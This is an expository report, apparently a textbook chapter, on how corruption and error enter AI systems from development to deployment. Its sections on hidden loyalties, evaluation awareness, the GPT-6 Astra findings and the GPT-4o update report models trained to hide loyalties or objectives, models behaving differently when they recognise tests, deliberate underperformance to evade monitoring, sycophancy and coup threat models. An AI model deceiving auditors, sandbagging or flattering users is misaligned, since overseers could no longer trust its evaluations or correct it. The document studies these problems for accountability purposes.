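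Singh and Castillo then gave each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produced, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This cut the share of non-returners wrongly flagged from 43% under their original scorecard to 28%, but raised the share of returners missed from 17% to 31%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a high score leads to. In the US health programme, a high score brought extra nursing, so giving every patient the lowest score would have denied help in doubtful cases. Another option is to withhold a prediction when the models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this reduced conflicting predictions about patients. The city could send applications without a prediction to a caseworker.

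### Algorithmic capture

Favouritism becomes algorithmic capture when a developer or official distorts a system so that it systematically benefits a chosen group. For example, the city might also use software to score bids for public contracts. A developer could add five points for any firm with a depot within ten kilometres, knowing that only a company owned by the deputy mayor's cousin has one. The extra points would raise the cousin's bid from 82 to 87, beating a rival's 85.

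The alternative would be to bribe the official who evaluates bids. Köbis describes this as the difference between breaking the rules and changing them. Like a changed setting in the benefits model, the depot rule works on a larger scale than a bribe, and it also lasts longer. The official may retire, move or ask for more money, but the rule stays until somebody removes it. It could even outlast the software if the city trains a new model on past awards and the model learns that firms with nearby depots tend to win.

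The comparison is less one-sided on visibility. A bribe involves a payment that at least two people know about, but the favour itself may look like ordinary judgement. Any auditor can read the depot rule in the code, and it works the same way every time. But the rule also has a respectable explanation, since a nearby depot might mean faster repairs. To show corruption, the auditor would need to learn who asked for the rule, when, and what they knew about the bidders. If the developer had instead picked a convenient model from hundreds of candidates, the auditor would find no suspicious line of code.

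The published examples of capture are hypothetical. Köbis and Transparency International give seven between them, from procurement to tax breaks, but none is a documented case. The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that capture is rare. *AI and Corruption* (AllahRakha, 2025), a review of laws and official reports, found that many public AI systems lack external checks, so capture could go unnoticed.

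The closest documented parallel involves ordinary software. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to limit pollution fully only during the test. In 2016, the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American case. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Volkswagen's conduct as a precedent for the risk that company insiders corrupt an AI model.

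### Hidden loyalties

A captured procurement system can only misdirect contracts, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people could use more capable models to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems take over that work, the plotters need fewer people. Someone who controls training could make a model secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve everybody. Governments and armies might then adopt it, and it could pass the loyalty on to later models it helps build.

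*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* distinguishes a loyalty that somebody inserts into an AI model on purpose from a goal that arises by accident during training. It does so in reply to the objection that researchers have already worried about models with hidden goals for a decade. The distinction is useful to an investigator because a deliberate loyalty has a culprit and a beneficiary.

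In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) takes the threat seriously but expects hidden loyalties to be easier to defend against than accidental ones. Defenders can plant loyalties in test models and study the traces, monitor the instructions people give to the AI systems doing the training, and probe for loyalty to a short list of likely beneficiaries. Banerjee puts that list at about 25 top-priority people, or 500 to 2,000 if it includes technical insiders. Catching one culprit makes a second attempt by the same person much harder. Models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, so they can check one another's work.

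Some of these defences depend on conditions that may not hold. Banerjee worries most about state actors and about company leaders, who can bypass monitoring, so monitoring instructions works only if the people doing it don't answer to those leaders. Cross-checking requires several companies with comparable models, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one will pull ahead of the others. The attacker also faces difficulties, because a loyalty inserted early has to survive months of further training, and companies keep updating their models after release.

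Researchers have already trained models to hide loyalties and objectives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes three small models trained to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could examine only the models' responses rarely detected the loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured. Auditors are more likely to succeed when they have access to more than the responses. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that Anthropic trained a model to hide an objective as an exercise. The model hid it well in normal conversation, but investigators with enough access could find it.

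Nobody has publicly documented an insider planting a hidden loyalty in a model on the market. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports a similar case, in which a leading model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a product can come to defer to one person, but it doesn't establish that anyone trained it to.

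### Checks during development

Change control means that nobody alters a model, its data or its settings without leaving a record and getting approval. The city could require its provider to log every training run, including the data, the settings, the results and the person responsible. Such a log would show when somebody added the depot rule, but not why, and it would miss work done on a computer outside the system. It also has to include the rejected models, because if the provider logs only the run that produced Model 1, nobody can tell that Model 3 existed. A complete log isn't yet practical for the largest models because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, storing a snapshot at every step of training would take an enormous amount of space.

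Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that a second person approve a model's release, as well as changes to its data. This stops a lone insider if the second person understands the change and is free to refuse it. It does little if both people report to the manager who wants the change. An approver also sees only what the developer submits, and Model 1's test results contain nothing to object to.

Outside inspectors can avoid those pressures, but what they can find depends on their access. Chou and colleagues conclude that inspectors who receive only documents, or who can only run test cases on a model, will miss both an edited model and a conveniently selected one. Inspectors with the training data and code can detect the editing by retraining the model and seeing that the result differs, but they still can't detect the selection, because the code does produce the chosen model. Explanations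 of a model's decisions are no substitute for this access. Galinkin cites research showing that a developer can make the explanations look innocuous while the model remains biased.

To catch selection, inspectors need a plan that the developer registered before training. The city's could read: "Train 200 models with these settings. Among those that find at most five fewer improper applications than the best model, choose the one with the smallest difference between districts in honest households inspected." Anyone could then check whether the provider followed the plan. The plan can't show that its rule is fair, but it lets people debate the political choice before they know who benefits. Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and found no field that requires such a plan. They think registration suits one-off analyses best, since the goals of a model in continuous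 use may change. For models in continuous use, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that the city can investigate a complaint about a past decision using the version in use at the time.

Finally, the provider can sign the finished model file. Signing software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and locks it with a secret key, so the benefits office can check that its copy matches. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signatures so that users can verify which version they are running. Without a signature, outsiders have to infer from a model's answers whether somebody has changed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet understand the limits of that method well.

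A signature can't show that the model was sound when the provider signed it. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which describes a system that produces signed records of training, acknowledges that its safeguards may not be enough if a model contains undetectable malicious logic. Someone who stole the secret key could also sign a replacement model. Batzolis and colleagues add that no signing standard is widely adopted, and that many developers distribute models without any way to check them.

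## Evaluation and the decision to release

Measuring a system and judging whether it is acceptable are separate jobs, as the ING study noted, and either can go wrong without the other. A provider may report a score that is too high, leading officials to approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. Officials may also have an accurate score and still release a system that isn't good enough.

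Suppose the city is about to launch its benefits chatbot. A tester asks it 1,000 questions, and it answers 70% correctly. If the questions don't resemble the ones applicants really ask, the test suffers from evaluation bias. Even if they do, the tester can't tell from the score alone whether the city should go ahead, because that also depends on what happens to people who act on a wrong answer and how often staff get the same questions wrong. Managers who have already announced a launch date will be tempted to conclude that 70% is enough. The city can make that harder by setting a minimum, say 72%, before anyone sees a score.

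### How picking the best score inflates it

The provider has 20 equally good versions of the chatbot, and each would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On any given set of 1,000 questions, a version will do a little better or worse than that by luck. The usual size of this variation, the standard error, is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points.

If the provider tests all 20 versions and reports only the highest score, luck will tend to inflate that score. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 2.7 points, above the true value. The provider can therefore expect a top score of about 72.7%. It can truthfully report this score and pass the city's minimum, although none of its chatbots has a true score above 70%.

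| Versions tested | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 71.7% | 37% |
| 20 | 72.7% | 84% |
| 50 | 73.3% | 99% |

In practice the gain is usually smaller, because the versions answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so there is no gain if all twenty versions always give identical answers. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score is 71.9%.

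The city can remove the inflation by testing the winning version on 1,000 new questions, where its expected score is 70% again. A bigger test also helps, because with 10,000 questions, picking the best of 20 adds only about 0.9 points. Real versions differ in quality, so it makes sense to test several and choose the best, but the winner's score on that test will still tend to overstate how good it is.

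A provider can also choose the test conditions, such as how long a model may work on each question. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts wondered whether the company had re-run tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also complained that OpenAI had not given the number of questions in its internal test for false statements, which outsiders need to calculate the standard error.

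Even honest testers may measure different things. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of an Anthropic model whose safeguards intercepted some prompts. In Anthropic's own apps, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those prompts, but testers who connected to the tested model directly got refusals. They could count each refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try the prompt, and the score depended on which they chose.

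*Measure*, part of the playbook for NIST's risk framework, advises organisations to record how they chose their metrics and which others they considered. If the provider's log of training runs also included its tests, the city could see whether 72.7% was the only result or the best of 20.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

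Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated whether some companies could choose which scores the public saw. They combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected a random sample of contests between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Providers did not have to publish the scores of these variants.

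The researchers then tried it themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated testing more variants, but they report inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20, so neither figure is much use as an estimate. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

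The leaderboard's operator, Arena, rejected much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also said the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Arena estimated that choosing among 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It added that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

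The last objection is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Luck alone gave one copy a higher score than the other, so a provider could have published the higher score and hidden the lower one. Arena's estimate of an 11-point advantage is more plausible than 100, and a model with that advantage would be expected to win only about 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model. But four models were within 17 points of each other, so 11 points could move a model up a few places.

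Arena also promised to say explicitly that every provider may test several variants, and to mark some scores as provisional. If more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, a score would stay provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Waiting for new votes works for the same reason as testing the chatbot on new questions. It is less useful against a model tuned to the tastes of the leaderboard's voters, because new voters will have the same tastes.

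Companies that test more variants also collect more prompts from the Arena, which they can use for such tuning. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the public leaderboard, but a correlation across existing models doesn't show that a model tuned on Arena data would gain as much with human voters.

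### Models that recognise tests

A release test is useful only if a system behaves in the test as it will in use. Recent language models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers report on it in system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a model. For example, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often remarked that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

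Models' awareness of being tested increased in 2026. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour were so far modest. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, investigators examined the model's internal states during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, they judged that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this influence changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the safety results are too good, too bad or about right.

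A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also told the models that they were being tested, which is different from letting them work that out.

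If a company's release rule allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass with the extra sentence and fail without it. Running more tests would not solve the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it detects a test, and the company needs to know how it behaves when it doesn't. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, though in their case engineers had programmed them to do so.

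OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. The 0% result is therefore stronger evidence about Astra's behaviour in the test than about its behaviour in situations that don't look like a test.

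Awareness of being tested could also undermine tests of dangerous abilities, which a model passes by doing badly. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, mostly by telling it to, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. This shows that Astra can do so, but not that it does so unprompted.

Developers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it is aware of being tested. But OpenAI warns that thoughts about grading and oversight may not stay readable in that reasoning as training continues. If a model mentions tests less often, it may have become less aware of them, or it may still be aware but no longer write about it.

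More realistic tests help, because tasks from real work probably look less like tests than invented dilemmas do. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given the company's coding agent, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. A developer could also run each test with and without clues that it is a test, as peralice did, and report the difference. If the difference were large, the people deciding on release would know not to rely on the score.

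### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, despite having warnings about it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

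OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial when it tested them one at a time. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The updated model then generally did well on standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B result was less independent of the training than it appears, because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hospitals had a similar problem with the algorithm that predicted medical costs, because the tests it passed also measured costs.

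OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Its written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, though, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI tested for false statements and deception mainly to track progress.

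OpenAI had to decide whether to act on the good scores or on a few people's unease. It launched the new version because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

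OpenAI's testing and its decision to release both failed here. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the fault that mattered. Its testers had noticed something, but OpenAI had not specified how much their opinion should count. Adding a sycophancy test fixes only the first problem, and the next fault may be one that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI promised to address both. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give some users early access in return for feedback, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. By September 2026, it required models of Astra's class to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely as coding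 agents. This requirement applies before public release, but OpenAI introduced it because of the model's hacking ability and an earlier security incident, not the GPT-4o update.

The published account describes an error of judgement and contains no evidence of commercial pressure. Such pressure may still have played a part, because a popular update is good for business, but only OpenAI's internal messages and records of the decision could show whether it did.

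Deciding whether to release a model still takes judgement when there is a formal risk rating. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. To judge the decision to release, readers would also need to know which rating would have stopped it.

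### An internal audit, stage by stage

OpenAI's testers had no formal procedure for turning their unease into a finding. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed a five-stage audit that a company's own auditors could follow before launch. Each stage produces documents. The paper illustrates the audit with two invented projects: a tool that screens reports of child abuse, and a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

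In the scoping stage, the auditors examine what the product is for and whom it might harm, before they do much with the system itself. The product team supplies its requirements and confirms which ethical principles it has promised to follow. The auditors write a social impact assessment, and a review board with varied backgrounds considers the project. The photo booth seems harmless at this stage, but a mistake by the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

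During mapping, the auditors establish who built what by listing the people involved, drawing a plan of the system and interviewing the engineers. They use the interviews partly to discover assumptions that no metric captures, such as an unspoken view that false alarms are worse than missed cases. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a system could fail and ranks them.

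Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe how the ranking works. Analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how it could be detected, and multiply the three scores. (The researchers describe the detection scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, but a high product can only mean high risk if a high score means that the failure is hard to detect.) For the city's chatbot, an auditor might compare these two:

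| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the right to appeal | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Gives the wrong opening hours | 2 | 6 | 2 | 24 |

The auditor would test for missing appeals first, although wrong opening hours are more common. But the scores are opinions, so a manager who wanted a quick launch could reduce the product to 72 by changing the 9 to a 3, on the argument that applicants would soon notice a missing appeal.

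During artifact collection, the auditors check that the development team has produced the documents it should have. These include a datasheet, which describes how the team collected its data, and a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can require the team to write it or write it themselves. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or younger.

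In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. They might test the screening tool on invented families that differ in race or income, or the smile detector on faces chosen to confuse it. They then rate each failure by both how often it occurred and how much harm it would do.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree with the engineers on a plan for repairs. They also collect all the documents in a design history file, modelled on the files that makers of medical devices must keep, so that others can later reconstruct the main decisions. The company goes ahead with the photo booth after adding more varied faces to its training data and making the smile trigger optional. It may delay or cancel the screening tool.

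### Auditors employed by the developer

The main argument for internal auditors is that they have more access than outsiders. Raji and colleagues point out that outsiders can usually examine only a model's outputs, often after it has harmed someone. Employees can see the training data and unfinished versions, interview the engineers and recommend cancelling a project before launch. Their documents can also help outside auditors later. Insiders at OpenAI noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong before the public had used it.

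But the same case shows that access isn't enough when the people with the warning can't stop the launch. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they are examining. An audit can become a way of managing the company's reputation. The auditors also measure a product against principles the company has chosen. If the provider has no principle about telling people of their right to appeal, its chatbot could pass without ever mentioning appeals. The procedure doesn't specify which systems a company should audit, so managers could keep an awkward project out of it.

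Audits are also slow, which Raji and colleagues consider necessary. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who work on the ethical risks of AI, and found that safety-engineering methods could provide useful structure but were hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The interviewees were giving first impressions, so the study doesn't show how well the methods work in practice.

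NIST would keep the people who verify and validate a system separate from its builders and, ideally, from those who test and evaluate it. Testing and evaluation produce the measurements. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. For the chatbot, one team would ask the 1,000 questions. To avoid having that team check its own choices, another would check whether the questions resembled real ones, how many versions the first team had tried, and whether 72% was a sensible minimum.

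This advice describes an ideal, and a small provider may not have enough people to follow it. NIST's playbook is more flexible. It suggests that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. It also advises organisations to check whether evaluators have enough independence, standing and resources, and whether they have an incentive to find problems. A testing team can therefore be separate from the developers and still fall short of this advice, for example if its bonus depends on the launch date.

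The city could combine the two approaches by giving an outside auditor the same access as the provider's own auditors. The auditor would receive every test result and the full design history file, interview the engineers in private and report directly to the city. The contract would also have to specify what happens if the auditor objects. Unless the contract or a law requires outside approval, the provider and the officials who want the chatbot can launch it despite the objection.

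## Deployment, monitoring and retirement

During deployment, an organisation connects a tested model to its daily work. It then monitors the system while it runs and retires it when it is no longer wanted. By the time the city's benefits model goes live, its developers have settled the target, the data and the training. But the city can still change what happens to applicants, without any record in the provider's training log, by moving a threshold, rewording an instruction to caseworkers or letting another office see the scores.

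### Going live

The first job is integration, which means connecting the model to live records. Suppose the training data recorded rent per month, but the city's new online form collects rent per week. The model will accept the smaller numbers and return scores that look normal. To find a fault like this, staff can run 100 old applications through the live system and compare the scores with those from the provider's tests. They can also run the model silently for a few months, scoring every application while inspectors choose cases as before.

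Caseworkers need to know what they may do with a score. The city could instruct them to treat a high score as a reason to inspect an application but not to suspend payments. The system should also log each score, the model version and the threshold in force, along with the caseworker's decision and reasons. Somebody outside the benefits office should keep a copy of the log, because an official who misuses the system may also be able to edit the office's version.

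Batzolis and colleagues point out that the deployer becomes accountable for human oversight and logging at this handoff, but typically can't see the development choices behind the system. The city therefore has to ask for that information in the contract, including any weaknesses the provider knows about.

### A forecast that became a target

An organisation can misuse an accurate model by using its output for a purpose the designers didn't intend, which Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias. The US company NaviHealth, which manages care for health insurers, has a tool called nH Predict that compares a patient with 6 million others in a database and forecasts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, that the tool was a guide for families and caregivers and did not determine coverage.

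The reporters found that staff treated it very differently. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, the algorithm forecast a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found she was owed thousands of dollars.

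NaviHealth's managers had turned the forecast into a target. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. *Denied by AI*, the summary the reporters wrote for the Online Journalism Awards, adds that employees who didn't follow the forecasts closely risked losing their jobs.

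An audit of the algorithm could have missed all this. The forecasts may have been accurate on average, and turning them into a rule required no change to the code. An auditor would have needed to read the managers' instructions and the staff's performance targets. Among the causes of a corrupted decision, incentive fits best, because insurers save money when stays are short. The allegations are still in court. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reported that a lawsuit against NaviHealth's owner, UnitedHealth, had survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

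Patients could appeal, but appeals often came too late to help. Dolores Millam's doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks, but she got a forecast of 15 days. She won her appeal only after going home with a bill of almost $40,000.

### Why reviewers go along with the system

Many organisations try to prevent bad automated decisions by having a person approve each one. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning. Review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much work or the output reads fluently.

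Experiments show how far doctors can defer to AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the performance of a real product.

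Training doesn't remove the tendency to rely too much on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

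A warning can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic-light rating generated by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. Both trials planted errors in half the cases, far more than a good system would make. But reviewers could also become less watchful when errors are rarer, so the results don't show that deference matters less with a better system.

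Some reviewers defer to an AI system because disagreeing with it is risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, and nearly three-quarters did when an AI system had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, or a third if they knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

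A caseworker at the benefits office could face a similar calculation. Suppose the office disciplines anyone who overrules a high score on an application that turns out to be improper, but never disciplines anyone for inspecting an honest household. A caseworker who is 90% sure that an applicant is honest runs a 10% risk of discipline by overruling the score, and no risk by accepting it. Managers would see very few scores overruled and might conclude that the model was excellent.

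Evidence from courts suggests that not every reviewer defers to an AI system. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that the first randomised field trial of risk scores, with 1,891 participants, found no effect on the main outcomes. Existing studies don't suggest that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and one found that the scores' influence declined over time. Judges are used to making their own decisions, while a NaviHealth case manager with a 1% target has much less freedom, so an organisation has to measure how much its own reviewers defer.

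The city could borrow the method of the medical trials and mix 20 applications with deliberately wrong scores into the caseworkers' files. If they accept 19 of those scores, the review isn't working. The city could also have caseworkers record their own view before they see the score. Researchers quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Forming a view first may also protect the reviewer from blame. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who wrongly overruled an AI system after reading a scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

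### The change to Grok's instructions

A chatbot normally receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its operator adds to every conversation. Editing these instructions can change the chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without retraining. On 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on the social network X. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software.

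xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, said that an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change broke company policy, and whoever made it had got around the existing review process. xAI promised three remedies: it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems that automated systems missed.

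If xAI's account is right, the change to Grok's prompt was tampering. But the company didn't name the person, give a motive or explain how the change got past its controls. If a manager had ordered it, it might have been an abuse of office instead, and an outsider couldn't tell which it was by reading the chatbot's answers. Some of those answers attributed the change to a rogue employee, but they aren't evidence of who edited the prompt.

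It wasn't the first such incident. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in February the chatbot had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that change on an employee too. The second remedy is therefore the most important, because a review can't prevent unauthorized changes if employees can bypass it.

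Publishing the prompts helps only if the published version is the one in use. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic replies, xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt that encouraged Grok to offend people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that this line did not appear in the published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically. By November 2025, xAI was regularly releasing the full text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

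The city's benefits chatbot could be changed in the same way. Someone could add the instruction "Do not mention appeals unless the applicant asks" to its prompt, and the signature on the model file would still be valid because the model hadn't changed. The city could require a second person to approve each edit and keep every version of the prompt. It could also automatically test the live chatbot every hour with a fixed set of questions, including one from an applicant whose claim has failed, and alert staff when the answer to that question no longer mentions appeals.

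### Drift and the Epic sepsis model

Drift, a change in the world or in users, can also make a deployed model less accurate even if nobody has modified it. For example, if the city raises the income limit for its benefit, a model trained under the old limit may keep flagging households that now qualify.

The lifecycle chart from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, has two phases for monitoring deployed AI systems. Operations and monitoring covers alerts, logs and incidents, while real-world performance evaluation compares the system's results with a baseline. An organisation can do the first well and neglect the second, because deteriorating predictions don't trigger error messages.

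A model built to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why that comparison is needed. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

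In one evaluation, Epic's sepsis model scored an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

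The study doesn't show that the model had ever worked well at Michigan, so it isn't evidence of drift, though people sometimes describe it that way. Part of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy came from how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had used billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Hospitals whose model was poor from the first day needed to test it on their own patients before relying on it, because monitoring for a decline would not have helped them.

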